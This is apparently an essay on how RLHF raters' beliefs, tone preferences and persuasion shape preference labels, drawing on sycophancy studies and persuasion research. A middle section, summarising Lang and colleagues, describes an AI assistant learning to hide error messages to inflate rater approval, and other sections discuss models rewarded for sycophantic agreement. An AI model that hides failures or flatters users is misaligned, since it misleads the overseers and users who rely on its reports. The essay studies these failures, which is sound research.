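A large number of unreliable labels can still be informative. Suppose each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two responses. A majority of five raters will be right about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Developers rarely have 101 people rate one pair, but a reward model can get a similar benefit by learning from many pairs that differ in the same way.

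InstructGPT provides some evidence for this. Its raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Even so, reward models trained on some raters' choices predicted other raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. The models had evidently learned something that the raters shared. In the final comparison, people preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. The labels explain only part of this preference, because InstructGPT also learned from answers written by people.

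But this test also relied on human preferences, so it couldn't reveal a mistake that most raters make. If 60% of raters mistake the more confident but wrong answer for the more accurate one, a majority of 101 raters will choose it about 98% of the time. Averaging cancels errors in different directions but reinforces errors that most raters share. Ghafouri and colleagues make this argument about their harm scores, where the inconsistent raters tended to be more lenient.

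Developers could use a more complex formula that estimates each rater's reliability or leniency. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this would help, but argue that it would not distinguish someone with a weak preference from someone with none. They suggest showing raters a few items twice, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. This would identify people who answer at random, but not a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", because that person would give the same answer each time.

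Even random errors can do lasting damage if they affect some qualities more than others. Accuracy often takes effort to check, while most people notice warmth immediately. Suppose raters who check the facts pick the accurate answer 90% of the time when two answers are otherwise alike, but only one rater in five checks and the rest guess. The accurate answer will then win 58% of the time. Suppose also that the warmer of two equally accurate answers wins 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these percentages into the following advantages:

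| | Advantage if every rater checks | Advantage if one in five checks |
|---|---|---|
| Being accurate | 2.20 | 0.32 |
| Being warm | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If the advantages add together, a reward model trained on raters who all check the answers will give the warm, wrong answer about knuckles a 21% chance of beating the curt, correct one. If one rater in five checks, that chance rises to 63%. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the 63% estimate more precise.

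## How a rater's beliefs enter the label

A rater comparing two answers will usually give some credit to the one they think is right, so their beliefs affect the label. How much those beliefs matter depends on what else the rater cares about. A very simple model with invented numbers illustrates this.

### Correctness and tone

Suppose the appeal of a response depends on its perceived correctness, meaning the probability the rater gives to its being right, and on its tone, from 0 for cold to 1 for warm. Each has a weight, $w_c$ or $w_t$, for how much the rater cares about it:

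$$\text{appeal} = w_c \times \text{perceived correctness} + w_t \times \text{tone}$$

Take the knuckle rater whose belief that cracking causes arthritis fell from 70% to 40%. They now give the curt, correct answer A a 60% chance of being right and the warm, wrong answer B a 40% chance. Let the weights be 2 for correctness and 1.5 for tone, and the tone scores 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Then

$$\text{appeal of A} = 2 \times 0.6 + 1.5 \times 0.2 = 1.5$$

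$$\text{appeal of B} = 2 \times 0.4 + 1.5 \times 0.8 = 2.0$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater picks B about 62% of the time when B leads by half a point. A will still probably lose, even though the rater's confidence in its claim has doubled from 30% to 60%.

The change of belief did help A. If the rater had stayed at 30%, A would have won 15% of the time instead of 38%.

With other weights, the label and the belief can agree:

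| Weight on correctness | Weight on tone | Chance of picking A at 30% confidence in A | Chance at 60% | Confidence at which A draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 15% | 38% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% | 52% | 57.5% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4% | 57% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 0 | 31% | 60% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 29% | 29% | never |

A rater who ignores tone will usually pick whichever answer they think is right. A rater who cares only about tone picks A 29% of the time, no matter how sure they are that A is right. When a rater cares about both, the ratio of the two weights determines how sure they must be that A is right before they are more likely than not to pick it. Tripling both weights, from 2 and 0.5 to 6 and 1.5, leaves that threshold at 57.5% but makes the rater's choices more consistent on either side of it.

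Real raters probably don't keep correctness and tone this far apart. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that raters missed more errors in assertive responses, so a confident tone may make a response seem more correct, and a rater could come to believe a claim because of its style. A warm tone is also hard to separate from agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) varied both together in their chatbots, so they could not tell which had affected people's ratings.

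### Where a rater ends up and how far they moved

The rater's starting belief doesn't appear in the formula for appeal. Only the belief they hold when they choose matters, so raters with very different histories can be equally likely to give the same label. With weights of 2 and 1.5:

| Confidence in A before reading | Confidence after reading | Change | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 38% |
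| 30% | 60% | +30 points | 38% |
| 50% | 80% | +30 points | 57% |
| 90% | 80% | −10 points | 57% |

A rater whose belief in A's claim fell from 90% to 80% is more likely to pick A than one whose belief rose from 30% to 60%. Collecting more labels wouldn't show how the answers changed raters' beliefs, because raters can't sensibly choose between answers they haven't read, so there is no group of non-readers to compare them with. To measure belief change, a developer would have to ask about belief separately, as persuasion researchers do.

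The model also allows A's lead over B to be split into three parts. Let $p_0$ be the rater's confidence in A's claim before reading and $p_1$ their confidence afterwards, and let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the tone scores:

$$\text{A's lead} = w_c(2p_0 - 1) + 2w_c(p_1 - p_0) + w_t(t_A - t_B)$$

For the knuckle rater, this comes to −0.8 + 1.2 − 0.9 = −0.5.

- The −0.8 is agreement with what the rater already believed. They came in thinking that cracking causes arthritis, which favours B.
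- The +1.2 is the effect of the belief that reading has just produced, which favours A.
- The −0.9 is tone, a quality unrelated to belief, and favours B.

Only belief newly produced by reading counts as adoption. Adoption is the largest of the three parts here, and it is in the opposite direction from the label the rater will probably give. Someone who was 60% sure of A all along gets 0.4 + 0 − 0.9, which is also −0.5.

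When people think two options are equally accurate, qualities unrelated to belief can be enough to decide which one they prefer. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants looked at notes that identified, explained and corrected ableist language, some written by a human annotator and some by an AI system. Participants agreed with the two about equally sentence by sentence, but 43.9% preferred the AI system's notes overall, while 23.4% preferred the human's. The paper attributes the gap to style and structure.

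### Do raters reward agreement?

The best-known evidence on this comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was friendlier, more truthful or better written. Each feature got a value of +1, 0 or −1. A regression then estimated how much each feature, $\phi_i$, contributed to the raters' choices:

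$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a lead into a probability, as the Bradley–Terry formula does. This is the weighted model with 23 features instead of two, and with weights, $\alpha_i$, estimated from real choices. On pairs not used to fit it, the regression predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data was right about 72% of the time.

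Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the strongest predictors of winning. It stayed near the top when the team left out a sixth of the data or one of the other features, though an authoritative manner was sometimes a stronger predictor. Truthfulness also helped. Even the largest effects were only about six percentage points, so a response that differed from its rival in one feature would be expected to win about 56% of the time at most. In the invented knuckle example, the difference in tone alone would give B a 71% chance of winning, so real effects may well be smaller than those in the example.

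The regression doesn't show what the raters believed. Its agreement feature concerns the user's views as they appear in the conversation, and a rater might favour an agreeable response because they share those views or because they expect the user to like it. GPT-4 also decided which response was more truthful and which was more persuasive, so even "persuasive" reflects GPT-4's judgement of the text, not its effect on anyone. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticises the whole field for not evaluating how people perceive the responses, even though sycophancy is about people.

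A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues includes the knuckle case. The team listed 266 misconceptions, one of which was that cracking your knuckles too much causes arthritis. For each, crowdworkers compared a paragraph that corrected the misconception with one that argued for it. The false paragraphs were unusually strong. A model wrote them under instructions to deceive people subtly, and the team used a reward model to choose the best of 4,096 attempts. Five people judged each pair. The team asked them only which response was better and told them not to look anything up.

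The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful paragraph, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. A misconception counted as harder if the AI model Claude 2 gave it a higher probability of being true, which the team used as a rough guide to how likely people were to believe it. This guide was very rough because Claude 2 gave 76% of the claims a probability below 1%, so most of the eight difficulty levels distinguish between claims it rated almost certainly false.

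People might do worse on harder misconceptions because they already believe them, or because the false paragraph convinces them. Only the second would be adoption. Asking the crowdworkers to rate each claim before they read anything would have helped distinguish the two, but the experiment recorded only their choices.

Later work has made the case against raters look weaker. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They had an AI grader go through three sets of preference labels, scoring how far responses agreed with users' claims and recording whether the claims were valid. One set was HH-RLHF, the dataset from the 2023 regression. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user than the other response did, minus the share in which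 it agreed less.

| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. When the two responses differed, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

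Much of the reward for agreement in HH-RLHF may therefore be a reward for being right. The 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena are more worrying because people there vote on answers to their own questions. Many of them probably believed the invalid claim when they made it and preferred the answer that agreed with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the differences between datasets partly reflect who was judging and what they were asked to do.

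They did not train a model on these labels, so their results don't show how much sycophancy such labels cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, while every post-trained version did so to some extent. Post-training also includes learning from example responses, so this difference doesn't show that preference labels are the cause.

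### Judging by what seems to have happened

A rater often has to guess at part of an AI system's work. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to search the web sees the answer but not the pages it came from. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what happens when developers train on such raters' judgements.

Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value by the rater's own standards, and $o$ the part the rater sees. From $o$, the rater forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what happened. They then judge what they see by the average value of the events that might lie behind it:

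$$G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Perceived correctness works the same way. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, an answer's average value is the probability that it is right.

The rater's choices between two pieces of work then follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of the true value. A reward model that learns from these choices learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, so training pushes the AI system towards whatever the rater believes is good. Usually the rater is right. Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both by comparison with the best possible behaviour.

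**Deceptive inflation** is behaviour that scores higher than the best behaviour because it makes the rater overestimate its value by more. Suppose an AI assistant is installing software in two steps. The first step works. The second has a 50% chance of failing, and the assistant can run it with a setting that hides error messages. Full success is worth 11, stopping after the first step is worth 1, a failure shown in the log is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the rater dislikes concealment. These values come from the paper's example, with the penalty for hiding set at 1.

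When the second step is missing from the log, the rater has to guess what happened. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the assistant never tried it and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. They will value the silence at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, much higher than the −4 they would give an honest error message.

| How the assistant runs the second step | True value on average | Value as the rater sees it |
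|---|---|---|
| Errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Errors hidden | 3.0 | 5.7 |

Training on this rater's choices would teach the assistant to hide errors. Honesty would score higher only if the rater thought it more than 83% likely that an assistant that reported no failure was hiding one, so a little more suspicion wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

**Overjustification** is behaviour that reduces the rater's underestimation of the work but makes the outcome worse. Lang and colleagues describe a PhD student who has an hour a week with their advisor. The student could report on the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time planning. If they fear that the advisor will underrate them, they may describe the work for the full hour. The advisor is then better informed, but the student has no plan for the next week. In the software version, a successful installation produces no message,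 so a sceptical rater doubts that it happened. The assistant learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read.

The paper proves that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training on such feedback prefers behaviour that is worse than the best available. On average, the value the rater sees minus the true value equals their overestimation minus their underestimation. If the new behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, this difference must be larger for the new behaviour, so overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both. Because the new behaviour looks better, a rise in overestimation is deceptive inflation, and because it is worse, a fall in underestimation is overjustification. The proof assumes unlimited data and that the same events always look the same to the rater.

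Neither failure corresponds closely to adoption. The assistant that hides an error asserts nothing. It gains approval without changing a belief, because the rater already tended to think silence was harmless and the empty log gives the rater no reason to reconsider. In the meeting, the advisor adopts true claims, but the outcome is worse. A developer who looked only for new false beliefs created by the system could miss both failures.

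The theory also leaves out the kind of influence that persuasion experiments measure. It assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and the paper explicitly excludes AI systems that tell people how things went, such as one that assures you your investments are growing when they aren't. A chatbot's answer consists largely of this kind of reporting. The theory's raters are also idealised, because they calculate average values, which real people don't do. The experiments that support the theory used simulated raters in small artificial tasks.

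A developer who knew what raters believed could make better use of their labels. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows that these evaluators thought they saw a grasp, the developer can still infer from their approval that they want the ball grasped, and can reward actual grasping in training.

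In their theory, a person values something by adding up its features, each weighted by how much the person likes it and how strongly they believe it is present. The knuckle model is a case with two features, so we can try the same correction on it. Replacing the rater's 60% and 40% with the truth, 100% for A and 0% for B, raises A's appeal to 2.3 and lowers B's to 1.2. A fully informed rater with the same tastes would pick A 75% of the time instead of 38%.

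This correction requires the developer to know the weights, and one pair of answers isn't enough to determine them. A 62% share for B fits weights of 2 and 1.5 and weights of 5 and 2.5 equally well, but with the second set of weights an informed rater would pick A 97% of the time. Lang and Forré work out when a wider range of examples removes this ambiguity. The developer must still find out what raters believe. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats people's beliefs as something a system has to estimate from text, clicks and other surface signals, and acknowledges that any benefit depends on how accurate the estimates are.

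### When labels follow beliefs closely

Instructions make a large difference. Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators only about correctness and paid them $3 for a right verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one, so the evaluators had little reason to reward warmth. A reward model tested by Sharma and colleagues also selected less sycophantic responses when the conversation began with the user asking for truthful answers above all.

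However, asking for truthfulness also makes persuasion more valuable. In the weighted model, moving the rater from 30% to 60% adds 1.2 points to A's lead when the weight on correctness is 2, and 3.6 points when it is 6. A response that moved the rater equally far towards a falsehood would gain the same amount. The instruction makes the label depend on what the rater believes, so something else has to make that belief depend on what is true.

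Checking a response can correct a rater's beliefs about it, but only as far as the checks go. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. Their verdicts correlated at 0.59 with whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, but only at 0.49 with whether it passed all of them. The evaluators' beliefs matched what they could easily check more closely than they matched the truth, so they could believe a program was correct when it worked only on simple cases. Some work is even harder to check. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted mathematical proof, which a rater may see in full and still be unable to judge.

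When raters already know the subject, their labels reflect what they believe, but reading a response is unlikely to change those beliefs much. With weights of 2 and 1.5, a hand surgeon who is 98% sure of A's claim before and after reading will pick A 73% of the time and will have learned nothing. Someone equally sure of the myth is confident but wrong, and will pick B 94% of the time, also without changing their mind.

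Some tasks involve no claims for a rater to believe. If a user wants a birthday poem for a colleague, a rater can hardly ask which of two poems is correct, so the label will reflect rhythm, humour and warmth. Some exchanges give raters even less to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues could not think of any preference that would lead someone to rate the chatbot's reply to "Hello" higher or lower.

Creative writing can still change beliefs, because stories and poems often contain claims about the world. A rater might compare two short stories about a pianist. In one, a doctor warns her that cracking her knuckles will ruin her hands. The rater might choose that story for its dialogue and also come to believe the myth a little more. Correctness would have zero weight in that choice, so the rater would have chosen the same story even if they had known the doctor was wrong.

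## How well ratings of a message predict its effect on belief

Communication researchers were comparing people's opinions of messages with the messages' effects long before chatbots existed. For example, a health agency with five draft anti-smoking adverts can rarely afford to test which one makes the most people quit. Instead, it asks some smokers to rate how convincing each draft is and broadcasts the one they rate highest, which works only if the ratings predict how well the adverts get people to quit.

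Researchers use "perceived effectiveness" for how persuasive people say a message is. Actual effectiveness is how much the message changes belief, attitude, intention or behaviour in tests. A high rating for persuasiveness is a kind of approval, and a change in belief or attitude is adoption, so decades of research on adverts is evidence about how closely approval and adoption are related.

### A correlation of .41

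Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 estimates of the correlation between the perceived effectiveness of a message and attitude. The average was .41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

This figure includes a correction for measurement error. Short questionnaires measure both ratings and attitudes imprecisely, which makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by a term that reflects how reliable the two measures are:

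$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

If both measures had a reliability of .80, for example, an observed correlation of .33 would become .41 after correction. A correlation of .41 means that ratings and attitudes share about 17% of their variation. The strength of the relationship seemed to depend on other factors, but Dillard, Weber and Vail's analyses gave conflicting results about how.

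They concluded that ratings are useful when developing campaigns and when actual effectiveness is hard to measure. Later research on tobacco supported this conclusion. Noar, Barker, Bell and Yzer combined six studies that followed people over time, and found that ratings of antismoking messages correlated at .26 with later intentions to quit and at .20 with quitting or trying to quit.

### Choosing between two messages

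In 2018 the communication researcher O'Keefe tested whether messages that people rate as more effective actually are more effective. O'Keefe collected 151 pairs of messages, from 35 studies, for which researchers had measured both perceived and actual effectiveness. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. When O'Keefe ranked the messages within each study on both measures, the average correlation between the rankings was −.05, or practically zero.

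These results are consistent with the correlation of .41. Suppose three people read leaflet A and three others read leaflet B. Both leaflets say, in different words, that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis. Each person rates their leaflet's persuasiveness out of 10, and a researcher records how many points their belief in the myth falls on a scale from 0 to 100. For simplicity, assume their beliefs wouldn't have changed without the leaflet.

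| Reader | Rating of A | Fall in belief after A | Rating of B | Fall in belief after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Undecided | 6 | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| Receptive | 8 | 18 | 7 | 22 |
| Average | 6 | 10 | 5 | 14 |

Across the six readers, the correlation between rating and fall in belief is .83, twice what Dillard, Weber and Vail found. But leaflet A has the higher average rating even though B lowers belief more on average, so an agency that relied on the ratings would print the less effective leaflet.

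The correlation is high because receptive readers give higher ratings and also change their minds more, whichever leaflet they get. The choice between leaflets depends on each one's average effect on belief, which can change without affecting that pattern. If B had lowered every reader's belief by eight points less, ratings would still correlate perfectly with changes in belief among each leaflet's readers, but A would be the better leaflet, lowering belief by an average of 10 points compared with B's 6.

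Some studies that researchers cite in support of ratings could not have shown which message was better. In a 2011 study of an HIV testing campaign, Davis and colleagues showed every participant the same three adverts and booklet. They could find out whether people who liked the materials were more likely to intend to get tested, but they had no other materials to compare.

### Ratings as a sign of what people already thought

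Receptive people may give higher ratings because they were about to change anyway. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting will probably find an antismoking advert convincing, and is also more likely than other smokers to quit. The rating would then predict quitting even if the advert had no effect on anyone.

Several studies fit this explanation. In 2013, Dillard found that people vaccinated against HPV rated messages promoting the vaccine more highly than unvaccinated people did. Also in 2013, Alvaro and colleagues found that committed non-users of marijuana rated antimarijuana adverts more highly than users did. The messages can't have caused these differences in behaviour, because the behaviour came first.

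People judge everyday arguments similarly. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, covers research in which people's prior beliefs affected their ratings of an argument's quality more than its actual quality did. The entry lists one successful replication (Deans-Browne et al., 2024), in which participants also preferred arguments that matched their beliefs.

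O'Keefe's 58% may understate how well ratings predict effectiveness, because tests of actual effectiveness are also imprecise. Two adverts for the same cause often have similar effects, so an experiment can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the true difference between two messages is two points and the experiment measures it with a standard error of three points. The better message will then come out ahead only about 75% of the time, so even perfect ratings would agree with the experiment in only about 75% of such pairs. Under these assumptions, ratings that agreed with experiments 58% of the time would pick the better message about 66% of the time.

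### The case for ratings

Researchers who defend ratings have tried to show that judging a message persuasive is part of the process by which it persuades. Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007), in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, compared two explanations for why people who judge a message persuasive also tend to accept its conclusion. The judgment may lead them to accept the conclusion, or they may judge the message persuasive because they notice that it has changed their minds.

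Two of their datasets, with 202 and 204 people, concerned messages that appeal to fear. Two more studies, with 140 and 237 people, used 13 public service announcements. The team analysed these four with structural equation models, which test how well different causal explanations fit the same correlations. The fifth study was an experiment with 119 people and two announcements. The results of all five favoured the first explanation.

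Dillard, Shen and Vail argue that ratings would be useless for planning campaigns if the second explanation were right. That seems too strong, because a rating that resulted from persuasion could still indicate which message had persuaded people more.

Finding that ratings cause persuasion also wouldn't solve the agency's problem. In the leaflet example, each extra point of rating goes with a further four-point fall in belief for both A and B, and the reader's judgement could be causing that fall. B still lowers belief more overall because, among people who give the same rating, it lowers belief by eight points more than A does, perhaps because it contains better evidence in duller prose. The agency would need to know every way a message affects people, and the rating may capture only one of them.

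The rating "this advert makes me want to avoid vaping" is closer to the outcome an agency cares about than "this advert is convincing". Ma, Gottfredson O'Shea and colleagues tested both kinds of rating in *Examining the Longitudinal Relationship between Perceived and Actual Message Effectiveness*. They call judgements of a message's potential to affect behaviour "effects perceptions", and judgements of its potential to make people attend to it and think about it "message perceptions".

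In their three-week trial, they randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either adverts from The Real Cost, a US campaign against vaping, or control videos. On each of the first three visits, participants watched three videos and answered questions about how susceptible they were to taking up vaping. They answered the questions again on a fourth visit, by which time the group that saw the adverts was less susceptible than the control group. The adverts also received higher ratings of both kinds than the control videos on the first visit, and those ratings predicted susceptibility on all four visits.

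This is better evidence than a correlation from a single sitting, because random assignment shows that the adverts worked, and they had received higher ratings than the control videos weeks earlier. But a professional advert against vaping should easily score higher than a control video on a question about changing behaviour. An agency usually has to choose between two professional adverts, and the trial compared the campaign's adverts only with the control videos.

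Ma and colleagues also report that effects perceptions "fully mediated" the adverts' effect, meaning that their statistical model attributes the whole effect to a path through these ratings. The political scientist Coppock, in an early draft of a book on persuasion, explains that random assignment isn't enough to support such claims. They also require that, within each group, nothing unmeasured affects both the ratings and the outcome. For example, teenagers whose friends disapprove of vaping may rate the adverts more highly and also be less likely to vape.

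Ma and colleagues give good reason to think that ratings can identify a message that fails completely. The evidence that ratings can rank several competent messages is much weaker, though nobody in this dispute has shown that ratings are useless.

### Rating evidence as poor and moving towards it

People can also be persuaded by a message they think is bad. The clearest evidence is a replication of an experiment that psychologists have long cited to show the opposite.

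In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The students rated how convincing each study was, from −8 to 8, and reported how far their own views had changed. Both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing. After reading both, supporters reported having become more supportive and opponents more opposed. Lord, Ross and Lepper concluded that mixed evidence pushes people further apart.

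Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, point out that this experiment had no control group, because all the students saw the same mixture of evidence. It therefore couldn't show how either study had affected anyone's views. The students also judged how their own views had changed, which is different from stating those views before and after.

Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online with updated versions of the original materials. They surveyed 1,659 people, invited the 933 who had clear and consistent views on the death penalty, and assigned those who took part to one of six pairs of research reports. Each report presented evidence that the death penalty reduces crime, evidence that it increases crime, or data with no clear pattern. Some people read two reports on the same side, some read one from each side, and the rest read at least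 one inconclusive report. Afterwards, participants rated their support for the death penalty and their belief that it reduces crime on scales from 1 to 7.

The published article reports 683 participants. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects eight mistakes without changing any conclusion, reports 686. Of these, 287 supported the death penalty, 395 opposed it, and four had no recorded starting position.

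To compare their results with the original study, Guess and Coppock looked separately at the 118 people who, like the Stanford students, had read one report from each side. Both groups again found the report that agreed with them more convincing. Supporters rated it 4.00 and the other report −0.10, while opponents rated the one that agreed with them 0.68 and the other −1.54. When asked how their views had changed, supporters again said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed.

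Comparing the randomly assigned groups gave a different result. The table shows the 118 people's ratings alongside the average effect, estimated from all six groups, of each additional report on belief that the death penalty reduces crime.

| Group and report | How convincing (−8 to 8) | Effect on belief (1 to 7 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, report that it reduces crime | 4.00 | +0.12 |
| Supporters, report that it increases crime | −0.10 | −0.36 |
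| Opponents, report that it reduces crime | −1.54 | +0.31 |
| Opponents, report that it increases crime | 0.68 | −0.20 |

Every report shifted belief in the direction of its evidence. Opponents of the death penalty found the reports in favour of it unconvincing, yet each one made them more inclined to believe that the death penalty works. Supporters were roughly neutral about the reports against their view and found them far less convincing than the reports in favour, but the opposing reports still lowered their belief that it works.

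In both groups, the report with the lower rating had the larger estimated effect. This may be partly because supporters already believed in deterrence, so their belief had little room to increase. The differences between the effects are also small enough to be due to chance, though only the +0.12 effect is too small to distinguish from zero. If Guess and Coppock had asked opponents which report was better, most would presumably have picked the one that agreed with them, and nobody would have guessed from those choices that the other report was changing their beliefs.

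Support for the death penalty changed less than belief about its effects. The estimates imply that replacing two reports against deterrence with two in favour would raise belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. According to the corrected figures, support would rise by 0.682 points among supporters but only 0.227 among opponents. The estimates for opponents are too imprecise to rule out no effect on their support. Opponents could accept that executions might deter some crime and still object to them.

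These are averages, so some people may have moved away from the evidence, as Guess and Coppock acknowledge. They also acknowledge that people may react differently to a research summary than to an opponent in an argument. But across this experiment and two others, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of their 24 estimates were in the direction of the information.

In a later draft of the same book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues that theories predicting the opposite confuse people's feelings about a message with its effect on them. One example is a newspaper article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, calls for a flat tax. Among people recruited online, reading it raised support for a flat tax on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Ten days later, 80% of the effect remained among Republicans and 58% among Democrats. Many of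 those Democrats probably disliked the article, but it still moved them towards its conclusion.

### Research on AI persuasion mixes the two outcomes

Some studies of AI persuasion measure belief change, while others ask people how persuasive a message is. Reviews often count both as evidence of persuasion. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) separate direct outcomes, such as changes in belief, from proxies, such as ratings of persuasiveness, in their survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, which they have since extended to October 2025. They warn that people can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own position.

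Some studies of AI persuasion measure a message's effect on people, and others measure how people rate the message. Costello and colleagues had people rate their belief in a conspiracy theory before and after talking with GPT-4, and belief fell by about 20%. Karinshak and colleagues had people rate vaccination messages, and those written by GPT-3 scored higher than official ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In other studies, crowdworkers read two texts and said which was more persuasive, a task that closely resembles preference labelling. Matz and colleagues measured both kinds of outcome and found that tailoring messages to people's personalities had smaller and less consistent effects on what people would pay or donate than on how persuasive they rated the messages.

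Even so, Noels and colleagues combine these outcomes when they compare AI systems with people. Their definition of persuasion includes scores on rating scales. For example, they list a study of a model trained to collect debts as showing better-than-human persuasion, but the result they cite is that experts rated the model higher than human debt collectors. They conclude that AI systems often match or exceed human persuaders, and a reader who sees only that conclusion can't tell how much of it depends on measured changes of mind.

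Combining ratings of messages with measures of persuasion can also distort an average. The two rating-based comparisons in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues both come from Karinshak and colleagues' work on vaccination messages, which offered no other measure. Hölbling and colleagues included them but warned that such ratings may overestimate persuasion.

Hölbling and colleagues found almost no difference overall between AI and human persuaders. The effect was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. When they analysed several features of the studies together, AI systems did better on health than on politics and, surprisingly, the older GPT-3 family did better than the GPT-4 family. Both comparisons based on ratings involved GPT-3 and health. They make up two of the five GPT-3 comparisons and two of the four health comparisons,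 so part of the apparent advantage of GPT-3 and of health topics could come from asking for ratings instead of measuring change. Hölbling and colleagues also caution that the analysis has too few studies for its number of variables.

More recent experiments still differ in what they measure. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) measured participants' agreement with a claim, which they rated from 0 to 100 before a conversation, after each of the persuader's messages, and at the end. *Never say never* (2026) mainly measured how persuasive messages encouraging people to do their physiotherapy seemed to participants, who each rated 25 messages.

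Perceived persuasiveness is also a main result in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), an experiment with 24 people and a chatbot that could adapt to their physiological signals. When the chatbot did this without their knowledge, their average rating of its persuasiveness rose from 2.33 to 3.75. After the researchers told them about the sensing, the difference shrank to 0.33 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The disclosure may have changed how people felt about the chatbot, but they may also have been tired of the conversations by then. Ratings alone can't show whether their views on the topics changed by different amounts.

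Some studies measure how much people think their beliefs changed, rather than the change itself. Participants in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), which compared ways of teaching people about sustainability, reported afterwards how much they thought their attitudes had changed. None reported a decrease. Lord, Ross and Lepper relied on the same kind of self-report.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) recorded both a rating of the AI persuader and a change in attitudes to eating, but it changed the wording of the attitude questions between measurements. Participants first reported how often they ate three meals a day, and later how often they would like to. Someone who skips breakfast and has always wished they didn't could appear persuaded without changing their attitude. Comparing groups would remove some of this error, but the change within one group would still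 be hard to interpret.

### Persuasive is not the same as helpful

A reward model has to rank responses, so the agency's problem of choosing between messages is more relevant to AI training than the correlation across people. If the sceptical, undecided and receptive readers each read both leaflets and gave them the ratings in the table, all three would prefer A, even though B changes beliefs more. Having the same person judge both leaflets removes differences in how generously people rate, but it doesn't make the ratings a better guide to which leaflet changes beliefs more.

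However, the figures from health campaigns don't transfer directly to preference labels, because people who rate AI responses answer a different question. Someone who rates an antismoking advert for persuasiveness is more or less predicting its effect on people, while NVIDIA's raters mainly judged how helpful a response was. A rater may find a balanced summary of the evidence on knuckle cracking very helpful but not at all persuasive.

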